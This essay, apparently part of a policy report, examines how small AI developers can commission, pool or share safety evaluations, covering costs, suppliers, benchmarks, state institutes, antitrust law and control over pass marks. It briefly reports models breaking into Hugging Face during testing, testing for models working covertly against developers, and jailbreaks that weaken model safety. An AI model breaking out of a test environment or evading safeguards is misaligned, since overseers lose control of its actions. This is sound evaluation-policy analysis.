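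During that time, the tester will want to talk to the people who built the model. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can speak freely only with OpenAI employees the company has approved in advance, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. A small client can give testers more access to its staff than OpenAI does. All the engineers at the chemistry company could join one call, and any of them could answer questions about the training data.

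Once the tests are finished, the tester sends draft findings. OpenAI checks drafts for factual errors and confidential information. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a fixed opportunity to correct errors, but no influence over the conclusions. Our chemistry company should check that the tester used the right version, instructions and tools. It should also ask for the transcripts of the model's answers, because its staff will need them to decide what to fix. It can then publish which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, as OpenAI did after the gpt-oss review.

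Clients can easily end up without a retest, because fixes come late and the release date is close. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that even AISI, a well-equipped tester, could not properly check the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked. For an earlier model, o3, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received both early versions and the final candidates for release. A small client should reserve a few days of the tester's time for a retest when it signs the contract. The tester can then repeat the tests that the model failed and a sample of those it passed, in case a fix has broken something else.

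The last step is the report. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a report should disclose: the system tested, its tools and surrounding software, the elicitation methods, the resources available to the tester, and the checks on the results. These details take little effort to record, and a client of any size can require them in the contract. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a reassuring result reflects a safe model or a cursory test. The report should also identify the exact version of the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

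### Who sells testing, and to whom

METR is one of the best-known evaluators, but a small developer cannot hire it. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it a large amount of free model access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve evaluations done in partnership with a developer between March 2023 and September 2026, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta joined METR's pilot in early 2026. METR has also tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen three times without the companies' involvement. The developer of a capable open-weight model may therefore get a free evaluation without asking for one, but only after the weights are public and it is too late to withhold them.

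Other research groups specialise in a few risks. Apollo Research tests whether a model would work covertly against its developer. Transluce is examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. A Future of Life Institute (2025) overview of outside testing before release also lists SecureBio and Pattern Labs. SecureBio covers biological risks, using methods that range from question sets to manual red teaming. Pattern Labs covers simulated network attacks and the discovery of software flaws. The clients in these accounts are nearly all very large companies. Thinking Machines, which had Apollo test its Inkling models, is an exception, though it isn't a typical small developer either.

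Commercial testers have more reason to want small clients. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, builds benchmarks that measure how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. Its customers include companies that make models and businesses choosing one. *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) announced a self-service product, Vals Smith, that turns any GitHub code repository into a custom coding benchmark, with 120 free credits for new users. A small team can easily buy this, but it measures coding skill, not safety. Vals is also releasing a new hacking benchmark and has begun work on mental health, which would be closer to what a small chatbot developer needs.

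Scale AI has made the most explicit offer to small developers. In February 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute chose it as the first outside evaluator to test models on the institute's behalf. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the company promised testing for "model builders of all sizes", who could test a model once and choose whether to share the results with government institutes around the world. Until then, the institute's voluntary testing had been with large companies, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale named mathematics, reasoning and coding as the subjects it would test, so a developer worried about chemical weapons would need other tests. It would also have to check that the offer still stands.

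Security firms and consultancies sell testing as one service among many. The publicly funded Apertus project, for example, got specialist hacking tests from Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland rather than from one of the famous evaluators. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to work inside Anthropic, testing safeguards and whether the models behave in line with human values. Firms like these generally take on anyone who can pay, but their knowledge of AI varies, so a buyer should ask to see an earlier report on a language model before signing.

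A small buyer will find it hard to compare suppliers. There are no technical standards for this kind of test, so assessors design their studies differently, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that their results are hard to compare. The Forum also says that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A client whose product is an agent that can run commands or send messages should ask whether the tester will let the agent do so during the test.

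### What it costs

OpenAI says that it offers to compensate all its outside assessors, with either money or free use of its models, and that no compensation depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money. OpenAI does not disclose the amounts. A small developer can just as easily promise that payment will not depend on the results. A later section on control considers whether paying the tester biases the findings anyway. Testers would usually not value free access to a small developer's models, so it should expect to pay them in money.

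Bowley puts the rate for experienced security testers in the UK at $125 to $190 an hour. At that rate, two specialists working two 40-hour weeks would cost $20,000 to $30,400, and two days of one specialist's time for the retest would add $2,000 to $3,040. Apollo's six people for four months come to about 3,200 hours, assuming the same 1,600-hour year, which would cost $400,000 to $608,000. These are rough estimates of labour costs based on security testers' rates, not quotations, and a chemical weapons specialist may well charge more.

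The client also bears transaction costs, the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing terms, checking the work and settling disputes. These are proportionally higher for small jobs, since a lawyer may need as long to read the contract for a two-week test as for a four-month one. Somebody at the company also has to prepare the model, answer the tester's questions and read the draft. At a company of twelve, that could take one engineer most of the two weeks. A second engagement with the same tester should be cheaper to arrange, because the contract already exists and the tester knows the model.

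### Too few evaluators

Funding for outside evaluators has grown quickly. METR raised commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, according to CNBC, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The comparison somewhat overstates the growth, since donors may pay commitments over several years. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million in August at a valuation of $400 million. Krishnan, its chief executive, wrote that revenue was already eight times the total for 2025. But these organisations are still tiny. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the largest AI companies each employ thousands.

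Demand from the largest companies has grown at the same time. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, METR worked on the investigation without payment, assigning two employees and a contractor. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document pledging, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Two months later, OpenAI signed up Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to carry out another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Anthropic was discussing similar work with METR and other non-profit evaluators.

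These figures cover only what the large companies want, so they don't show whether small clients will wait longer. The effect probably differs by type of test. Small developers were never in METR's queue, so they lose little if METR gets busier. Apollo, however, has worked for a company below the very largest, and while six of its people are at OpenAI, they are unavailable to anyone else. Specialists in biological and chemical weapons were already scarce. Hacking tests should be less affected, because many long-established security firms have testers who can learn to work with AI models.

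New money will help, but not immediately. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC he expects an influx of capital into the field. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly but warn that quality could suffer. That warning matters a lot for small clients, who are likely to get the new firms and junior staff and are the least able to tell a weak evaluation from a strong one.

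Some testers told Axios that their test periods were short, which may mean that some large companies fit testing around a fixed launch date. A start-up with a flexible release date could offer to take whatever weeks the tester has free, perhaps for a lower fee. It should book those weeks as soon as training starts. It can also run the cheap public tests itself and save the scarce specialists for questions that only they can answer.

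### Depending on one supplier

A developer that always has its model tested by the same company benefits from the tester's growing knowledge of the model, but also comes to depend on the tester, most obviously for the tests themselves. Vals keeps its test sets private so that the questions do not end up in training data. A client that leaves Vals therefore cannot run the same questions elsewhere to see whether its next model is better or worse than the last. It could at least keep the same procedure, because Vals has published the infrastructure it uses to run evaluations. Goodfire's work for OpenAI relies on Goodfire's own platform for analysing a model's internals, and a client without research staff would find that kind of analysis hard to repeat after the contract ended.

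The contract can reduce this dependence. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, the tester keeps the right to use its work for research and teaching, or gets that right back by licence. This suggests that OpenAI otherwise controls at least some of what the tester makes for it. A small client could ask for similar terms for any tasks written specially for its product. A tester will refuse to hand over a standard test set that it sells to other clients, but it should be more willing to hand over the transcripts, the scoring rules and the settings of each run. If the tester builds the special tasks in free software such as AISI's Inspect, the client or another tester can run them later.

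Dependence on a supplier's judgement is harder to prevent by contract. If nobody at the company has run a test for two years, nobody there can tell whether the supplier has made a mistake or whether a proposed test is worth its price. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessment complements internal safety work but cannot replace it, partly because internal staff know the system better. The Forum represents companies with large internal teams, but its point probably applies more strongly to a small company, which may lose its testing skill when one employee leaves. One member of staff should keep running a few public tests and read the supplier's transcripts, even when the supplier does everything else.

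Suppliers also change or disappear. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe many assessors as small and warn that some may rely too much on contracts with a single AI company. Such an assessor could close if its main client left, whatever its smaller clients did. Donation-funded groups depend on their donors in the same way. A venture-backed supplier has money for now, but its investors will expect growth, and it may raise prices or drop small accounts to focus on large ones. It may also be bought. According to a press report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

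When a developer changes testers, the new one has to learn the product. Testers' methods also differ so much that a change in the score may reflect the tester and not the model. The best way to separate the two is to have both testers examine the same version once, which means paying twice for one release. A cheaper method is for the developer to keep a small set of its own tasks and have every tester run them. Even 50 tasks would show a large change in the model.

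### Certificates and insurance

A start-up may care less about the evaluation report than about a certificate it can show to a customer, or an insurance policy that covers harm its product might do. An evaluation helps an insurer estimate how likely a claim is. If the insurer charges less for a product that has passed, the developer recovers part of the cost of the test. Insurers also have a reason to want honest tests, because they lose money when a certified product they insure causes harm.

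Brundage and colleagues say that insurers, among others, need reliable ways to verify that a developer's safeguards exist. Their contributors include two people from the AI Underwriting Company and one from UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products in many industries. They recommend that governments quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies, and that governments buying AI from frontier companies specify explicit cover for AI-related risks. Because this market is still unsettled, a start-up with an ordinary business policy should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers harm from its model before paying for anything meant to fill a gap in cover.

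What a certificate covers depends on its design. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as false medical information or faulty code, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine how the company makes safety decisions as well as the model itself. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company says and can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of one system. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. The proposal is for frontier AI, defined as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and few small developers will train such a model themselves. For a start-up selling a customer-service agent, a useful package would concentrate on the finished product, testing whether users can get round its safeguards,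 whether it reveals other customers' data, and how often it gives harmful or false answers.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the test behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme for accrediting frontier auditors and a separate body to check their work, and the Frontier Model Forum describes accreditation standards as at an early stage. A buyer therefore has to find out who ran the tests, how many times they tried to break the safeguards, which version they tested, and what happens when the product changes. A start-up may change its instructions or underlying model every few weeks, so a yearly certificate could describe a version that is no longer in use. If the insurance depends on the certified version, a routine update could leave the company without cover unless the policy allows for changes or a quick retest.

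Inspection and insurance developed together in the steam boiler industry. Koivula and Tlaie describe a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 that killed one person and injured several others. A qualified technician could have found the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. In response, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the inspection bodies known as TÜV. Its members no longer each had to find and hire an inspector.

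## Pooling the testing with others

A brewery with one or two boilers cannot keep a qualified technician busy all year, but twenty such businesses together may be able to. The German boiler association also insured its members, so an explosion at one member's works could cost the others money, and they all had a reason to want strict inspections. Koivula and Tlaie offer the association as a model for AI companies and want those companies to create trusted outside assessors before the first disaster.

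Smaller AI developers are in much the same position as the brewery, because they need expensive skills for only a few weeks per release. But pooled inspection is easier for boilers, since one technician can check them all for the same corrosion and faulty valves, and a boiler that passes changes only slowly. A medical chatbot and a coding agent can fail in quite different ways, and either may change within weeks. AI start-ups that share a tester may well be competitors too, unlike a brewery and a cotton mill that share an inspector.

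### What developers can share

Test questions are the easiest thing to share, because many developers can use the same set, at least until models have trained on it. One shared benchmark, AILuminate, has more than 24,000 prompts. If writing and checking each prompt took only five minutes, the work would take 2,000 hours, more than one person's working year. Sharing saves each developer that work, but they have to agree on which harms the questions cover and which answers count as failures.

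A shared test facility needs a more detailed agreement. Twenty developers could split the estimated $100,000 to $152,000 cost of a simulated company network, each paying $5,000 to $7,600 plus the cost of its own runs. The group would have to decide who maintains the network, who gets it first when several releases fall in the same week, and who pays if an agent escapes. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists shared computing power among the ways AI companies could cooperate, and notes that it would support smaller labs and protect safety work when resources are short.

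Software is simpler to share because open-source licences settle most of the terms in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* reports that nearly 40 companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and SAP, joined an alliance in July 2026 to build open-source security tools for AI. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the first members. A small developer could use these tools without joining the alliance.

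Developers can also share specialist staff. Three start-ups that each need a virologist for four months a year could employ one between them, which would probably cost less than hiring consultants and would give them someone who gets to know their models. They would need to agree on who the legal employer is, whose model gets tested first, and what the virologist may tell one company about another. This seems most practical for companies that already trust each other and do not compete, such as spin-offs from the same university.

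Sharing results saves the most work when developers start from the same model. Every company that adapts it needs to know what the original can do with its refusals removed. One careful test could establish this for all of them, although each would still have to check its own version after retraining. The companies would have to agree on the method and the exact version to test, and promise to share bad results as well as good ones.

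The last option is to share only money. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors, so that no company hires its own. Each contributor might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate that a top company's contribution would be roughly $10 million to $50 million. A start-up that paid the same share of a $2 million budget would contribute $1,000, while two weeks of outside testing might cost $20,000 or more, so the large contributors would have to subsidise its test. Koivula and Tlaie designed the fund for frontier companies, and opening it to small ones would also require a rule for whose models get tested first.

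### Industry benchmarks

AILuminate is the most developed shared safety benchmark whose rules small companies can help write. MLCommons, a non-profit that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI hardware, runs it with the AI Verify Foundation, another non-profit. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy, indiscriminate weapons and bad specialist advice.

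The test sends a chatbot a large set of hidden prompts. A group of specialised models marks each answer as acceptable or not, and people check a small share of the marks. The chatbot receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard. Developers can look for faults beforehand using a separate set of practice prompts. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), no developer in the first round saw the test prompts in advance or had access to the grading model.

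Anyone may join the working group that designs the benchmark, so a start-up can argue for including a particular hazard if it can spare someone to attend the meetings. For the first version, volunteers led eight strands of work and the group decided by consensus on questions such as which hazards to include, while MLCommons contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. The MLCommons board has seats for academics, small companies and large ones.

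Full membership is expensive for a small firm. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists annual dues of $18,000 for a company with 10 to 499 employees and $90,000 for a larger one. New members also pay a joining fee equal to their annual dues, which brings the smaller company's first-year total to $36,000. Academics can join free, as can organisations with fewer than ten employees, which join as observers if the board approves. MLCommons had announced an increase from June 2025, so the current figures are probably higher.

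The MLCommons membership fee would pay for two specialists to test the twelve-person company's own product for two weeks. Members can vote and submit results to all of MLCommons' benchmarks, but many of these measure speed. A small developer interested only in safety would probably do better to join the AILuminate working group, which requires no membership, and to pay for tests separately if it can. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (February 2026) sets out plans for a paid testing service. Developers would practice on private benchmarks while tuning a model and then take an official test, and a risk label would present the results more simply.

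A pool could charge occasional users per result, as SPEC, an older consortium that publishes computer performance benchmarks, does. For several of its tests, SPEC charges non-members $500 per published result, while members can publish any number for free. Non-members also need a licence for the software. With a similar fee for safety results, a start-up that releases two models a year would not have to help fund the whole consortium.

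Many contributors can find faults that a small team would miss. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the makers of MLCommons' trial benchmark found a series of problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers, far more than a twelve-person company could assign to a test of its own, then worked on fixing them for the full version. The list of possible failures kept growing for months afterwards.

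The finished test is still narrow. Ghosh and colleagues limit the first version to general-purpose chatbots, US English text and one question with one answer, so it cannot catch harms that develop over a long conversation. It also tests refusals rather than dangerous abilities. MLCommons (2025) announced a jailbreak benchmark of 39 models in October and reported that every model was less safe under a jailbreak attack than without one. A company that retrains a model on chemistry papers could use both benchmarks to check the model's refusals, but it would still need a chemist to assess its knowledge of chemistry.

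### Company clubs

The Frontier Model Forum pools knowledge among the largest developers. Felstead lists its 2025 members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They exchange safety information under a voluntary arrangement, about which little is public, and support outside research through a fund. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members pay for its work through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it.

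Few smaller developers could join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Membership* requires evidence that an applicant can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and a commitment to support the Forum financially for at least three years, though it names no amount. An applicant must also have published guidelines for managing risks, have a safety review that can delay or stop a release, and support outside evaluations.

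The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a developer some months behind the leaders could meet this definition. The Forum's requirements for scale and money are more likely to keep a small company out. Non-members can read the Forum's published guidance, such as its report on outside assessment, but don't have access to what members share privately.

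Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. OpenAI confirmed the work in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies modelled the body on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. They hoped to launch it by early 2027 and originally wanted it to have federal oversight.

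It is unclear what smaller developers would get from the body. Li Jia, a reporter for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, writes that the working group had not decided who could join or whether the body would test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face assessment at first, though they might later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers with little say in the standards. A small company could then have to meet a standard that its largest competitors wrote, without getting any of the shared testing.

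### Testing each other's models

Two developers can pool tests without founding an organisation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models. The companies presented the exercise as the first of its kind, and Felstead describes it as a demonstration that rival labs can work together on safety. Each company had its models tested with methods its own staff had not designed, and neither had to hand over its test set or model weights.

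Felstead's main criticism is that the companies tested models they had already released. Such a test can lead to a fix or a better next version, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release the model. Testing unreleased models would be more useful but would require more trust, because a competitor with access to one could see what the company is about to sell.

The exercise is evidence only about two of the richest AI companies, which already had large collections of tests. Two start-ups could copy the basic arrangement for little more than staff time and computing costs. The makers of a tutoring chatbot and a therapy chatbot, for example, might each have test questions about self-harm or vulnerable users that the other had not thought of. The swap would be less useful if both had only run the same free public benchmarks, and it would not give either company access to a weapons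 expert. They would also need a written agreement on the version to test, the time allowed, and what each may publish.

### Testing at public expense

State institutes spread the cost of testing over all taxpayers. Their network has members in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If an institute agrees to test a developer's model, the developer can get specialist staff and secure facilities that it could not afford itself, possibly without a fee. But the developer cannot order a test as a paying client can, and the institute may have more urgent models to examine.

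FedScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. That November, the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Institutes with limited staff have good reason to start with the most capable models. The Apertus project is an encouraging exception, since two Swiss state bodies examined its models before release. But Apertus was a public project of national interest, and an ordinary start-up may find it harder to get the same attention.

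The institutes also share methods that any developer can use. The French institute has published advice for evaluators with few resources, which is to first identify the decision a test will inform and the result that would change it, then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if those show a warning sign. A small developer could use the same approach to persuade an institute to help, since a worrying result from a light test is a better reason to ask for a state chemist's time than a general wish for a safety check. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, which suits companies that build products on someone else's model.

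Under the February 2025 arrangement, Scale AI and the US institute were to develop tests together, and Scale would run them. The arrangement promised developers of all sizes a single test with shareable results, which would have opened state-backed testing to many more of them. The institute would use the data to inform standards, and governments would avoid the expense of building enough testing capacity themselves.

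The promised saving depended on other institutes accepting the result. Scale said only that it hoped to set up similar programmes with them, so a developer that shared its results could still have faced a second test abroad. Scale also said that details for interested companies would follow within weeks. It has since tested Thinking Machines' models, but Thinking Machines brought it in directly rather than through the public scheme. This is evidence that Scale works with developers outside the very largest, but it doesn't show that the scheme delivered what it had promised them.

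### Why pools fail

Pools are vulnerable to free riding, which means using something others have paid for. Suppose a test network costs $120,000 to build and is worth $30,000 to each of ten developers. None would build it alone. If all ten share the cost, each pays $12,000 and comes out $18,000 ahead. But if the finished network is open to everyone, a developer that doesn't contribute saves $12,000 and gets the same benefit.

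The pool can still work with six free riders, because the other four pay $30,000 each and break even. If one more leaves, the remaining three would each have to pay $40,000 for something worth $30,000 to them, so nobody builds the network. All ten developers end up worse off, even though each made a sensible choice. Felstead quotes earlier work by Askell and colleagues that describes the same problem in competition over AI safety, where everyone would gain from cooperation but each company believes it would do better by defecting.

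Pools usually discourage free riding by reserving some benefits for those who pay. SPEC charges non-members for each published result. MLCommons keeps its official prompts private, so a developer that wants an official grade has to go through the consortium. The boiler association could deny insurance to an owner who did not join. Public funding avoids the problem by making everyone pay through taxes. One large member may also pay for most of a test because it needs the test anyway. Smaller members then pay little, but they have less influence over what the test covers.

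Differences in risk are harder to fix. Ghosh and colleagues describe AILuminate's approach to language and region as a common denominator, which lets companies in many countries use one benchmark. But such a shared test would have missed the Apertus model's failure in Serbian. As a pool takes in more kinds of developers, either the test grows or less of it is useful to each member. Pools of companies in the same trade avoid this problem, but their members are the most likely to be direct competitors.

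Agreement also takes time. The network of state institutes began in 2024 and completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. MLCommons was faster, releasing a trial version and the full benchmark in 2024, but it postponed covering other languages and longer conversations. A start-up that must release in six weeks cannot wait for a committee to define a new hazard, but it can write twenty questions in an afternoon and offer them to the pool afterwards.

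### Competition law

Companies that want to pool tests with rivals also have to consider competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the reason for them, such as agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead argues that joint testing, sharing incident reports and building test models together are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such cooperation.

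Trouble is more likely to come from side agreements. Two companies that share testing costs might agree not to undercut each other so that both can afford the tests, which a court could treat as price fixing. They might also divide the market to avoid duplicating work, with one selling to hospitals and the other to law firms. Even a booking calendar for a shared facility could reveal when each member plans to release its next model. An independent manager can keep the calendar private, which is partly why Koivula and Tlaie suggest a non-profit administrator for their fund.

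The greatest legal risk comes from linking test results to a joint decision not to release models. Felstead examines a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a dangerous result for one developer would lead others to pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge, but a contract between competitors to pause could look like a restriction on output, which courts normally condemn without weighing the benefits.

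Alaga and Schuett also consider a version in which all the companies hire the same auditor and promise to pause if it finds a danger in anyone's model. Felstead thinks this still resembles a joint restriction on output, although an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue that the rule of reason should apply. A law requiring the pause would remove the problem. A small pool that only shares an evaluator can avoid most of this risk if the evaluator reports to each member separately and each member makes its own release decisions.

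Existing law gives some protection to joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying joint venture. Companies that notify the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount, and may recover their legal costs if they win. Felstead thinks designing and running safety tests together would probably qualify. The main protection applies to companies making or carrying out a contract, so two start-ups that swap tests by email would be wise to sign one. The Act does not protect agreements to restrict sales or divide markets, or exchanges of prices and similar information that the project does not need.

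Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the remaining uncertainty:

| Remedy | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the 1993 Act | Allow temporary, reviewable pauses in response to defined safety risks | Congress would have to pass it |
| Exempt the sharing of safety information | Protect exchanges about serious model risks, as a 2015 law does for cybersecurity threats | Congress would have to pass it |
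| Issue new guidelines for cooperation between competitors | State which safety projects the authorities consider lawful | Private parties could still sue, and a new administration could change course |
| Ask the Justice Department to review a plan | Tell the companies whether it currently intends to sue | The department may decline to answer and can change its mind |

Felstead wrote about frontier companies, but the analysis is more favourable for small ones. Guidelines that the authorities issued in 2000 included a safety zone for many collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Felstead considers that limit of little use to the leading labs, but a dozen start-ups would often have fallen well below it. The authorities withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and were working on an update by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*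 (2026), so small developers would benefit if a similar threshold returned.

American officials have since shown little enthusiasm for a special antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reviews statements from September 2026, after leading companies called for slower development of frontier AI. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

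These statements are reassuring about joint testing but much less so about joint slowdowns. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the 1993 Act only partially protects companies that agree to slow development. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading developers coordinated such a slowdown. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether slowdown agreements should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

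For a small pool, the review on Mondaq advises defining the project narrowly, exchanging as little commercially sensitive information as possible, and keeping each company's decisions independent. It also advises companies to consider whom their arrangement might shut out. Small developers should therefore let comparable companies into their own pool on fair terms. They may also have grounds to object if a group of larger companies makes its tests a condition of doing business but will not let them take part.

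## Who controls the tests, the pass marks and the results

Large companies that make their own tests a condition of doing business gain some control over products they don't own. How much control they gain depends on which decisions they take over. Every evaluation involves five decisions: which risks to test for, which test to use, where to set the pass mark, whether to release the model, and what to publish.

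For the twelve-person company that retrained a model on chemistry papers, choosing the risks means deciding whether to check if the model helps with weapons, gives laboratory staff bad safety advice, or both. Choosing the test means choosing the questions, the elicitation and the grading. The pass mark is the score that separates an acceptable result from a worrying one.

| Power | In-house | Outsourced | Pooled |
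|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks | Developer | Developer, in the agreed scope | Pool or state institute |
| Choosing the test | Developer | Evaluator, within the scope | Pool or state institute |
| Setting the pass mark | Developer | Developer, unless the evaluator sells a grade or certificate | Pool for its own grade, developer for release |
| Deciding on release | Developer | Developer | Developer |
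| Publishing the findings | Developer | Evaluator writes, developer often has to approve | Depends on the pool's rules |

Under all three arrangements, the developer decides whether to release its model, unless a law or a joint agreement to pause takes away that choice. It is less clear who sets the pass mark. MLCommons sets the boundaries between AILuminate's five grades, but it cannot stop anyone from releasing a chatbot that gets the lowest grade. If hospitals bought only chatbots with the top two grades, the boundary below those grades would become a pass mark for every company that sells chatbots to hospitals.

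Even when it doesn't choose the questions, a developer can influence an outside test by deciding whether it happens and how long the testers get. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's safety framework 25% for having outsiders repeat its tests, because OpenAI promises outside evaluation in the framework only where the company considers it necessary. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model and delivered four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio had to narrow its assessment. Small developers have less power over their testers than OpenAI does, but a start-up with a fixed launch date could also unintentionally give them too little time.

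### Two arguments about control

A founder who wants to keep the testing in-house could argue like this:

1. The right risks, tests and pass marks depend on the product and the people who use it.
2. A small developer knows both better than an outsider does.
3. A tester with many clients prefers a standard test, and a small client cannot pay enough to change it.
4. Customers treat the outsider's grade as the verdict, so the developer has to work towards that grade even if it measures the wrong thing.

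The founder concludes that using outside evaluation would replace a good standard with a worse one. The second premise is the weakest. It is plausible for tests of bad advice or wrongly blocked messages, but a company without a virologist gains little from being able to set its own pass mark in virology, because it doesn't know what a score of 40% would mean.

A customer could reply with a different argument:

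1. A customer usually cannot check how the developer arrived at its result.
2. A developer that chooses the risks, the test and the pass mark can choose ones its model will pass, without telling a single lie.
3. It has a reason to do so, because it wants to sell the model.
4. The customer cannot tell a sensible choice from a convenient one.

Customers should give a good result less weight the more control the developer had over the test, the pass mark and the reporting. On that view, most published results from the largest companies should carry less weight. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and finds that 68% were internal. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that the same companies also decide which failures matter and what the public should know about them.

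The customer's first premise is weaker for open-weight models. Anyone with enough processors can repeat the Apertus jailbreak tests, so the project would risk being caught if it published a flattering number. A developer that keeps its weights private can get part of the same benefit by publishing its test plan and pass mark before it runs the test.

The founder is worried about whether the test suits the product and the customer about whether to believe the result, so both can be right. A small developer can give up some of the five powers and keep others. It can keep a large say in choosing which risks to test, where its knowledge is most useful, and give up its veto over publication, where its interest in the result does the most damage.

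### A vendor with a fixed product

Under the scheme that Scale AI and the US AI Safety Institute planned in 2025, a small developer would have had no say over the questions, which supports the founder's third premise. But it would still have controlled its product's release and who saw the score, so if the test suited its product badly, it would have lost only the fee.

A fixed test helps the developer's customers because a vendor that gives every client the same questions cannot easily soften them for one. But the developer can still choose which results to share. Suppose three vendors' tests would each wrongly pass an unsafe model one time in five, and their errors are unrelated. A developer that buys all three and publishes only the best result has a 49% chance of having a pass to show its customers. Customers should therefore ask for a list of every test the developer commissioned for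 that version of the model, including those it did not publish.

### A benchmark that large members write

A small company in a consortium may write some of the test questions but have little control over what the score means. Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority over a test's design. Framework authority covers what counts as harm, which metrics and automated graders to use, and how to analyse the results. Content authority covers the tasks, data or languages that a participant adds within a framework that others set. In the state AI institutes' joint exercises, the Kenyan researchers who built new tasks had content authority, while the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

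Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed a test without controlling the computing, money and model access behind it had partial independence at most. The study did not cover industry consortia, so it applies to a start-up in one only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close. A start-up that sends twenty questions to a working group has authority over the content, while the members that supply the graders and the computing are better placed to shape the framework.

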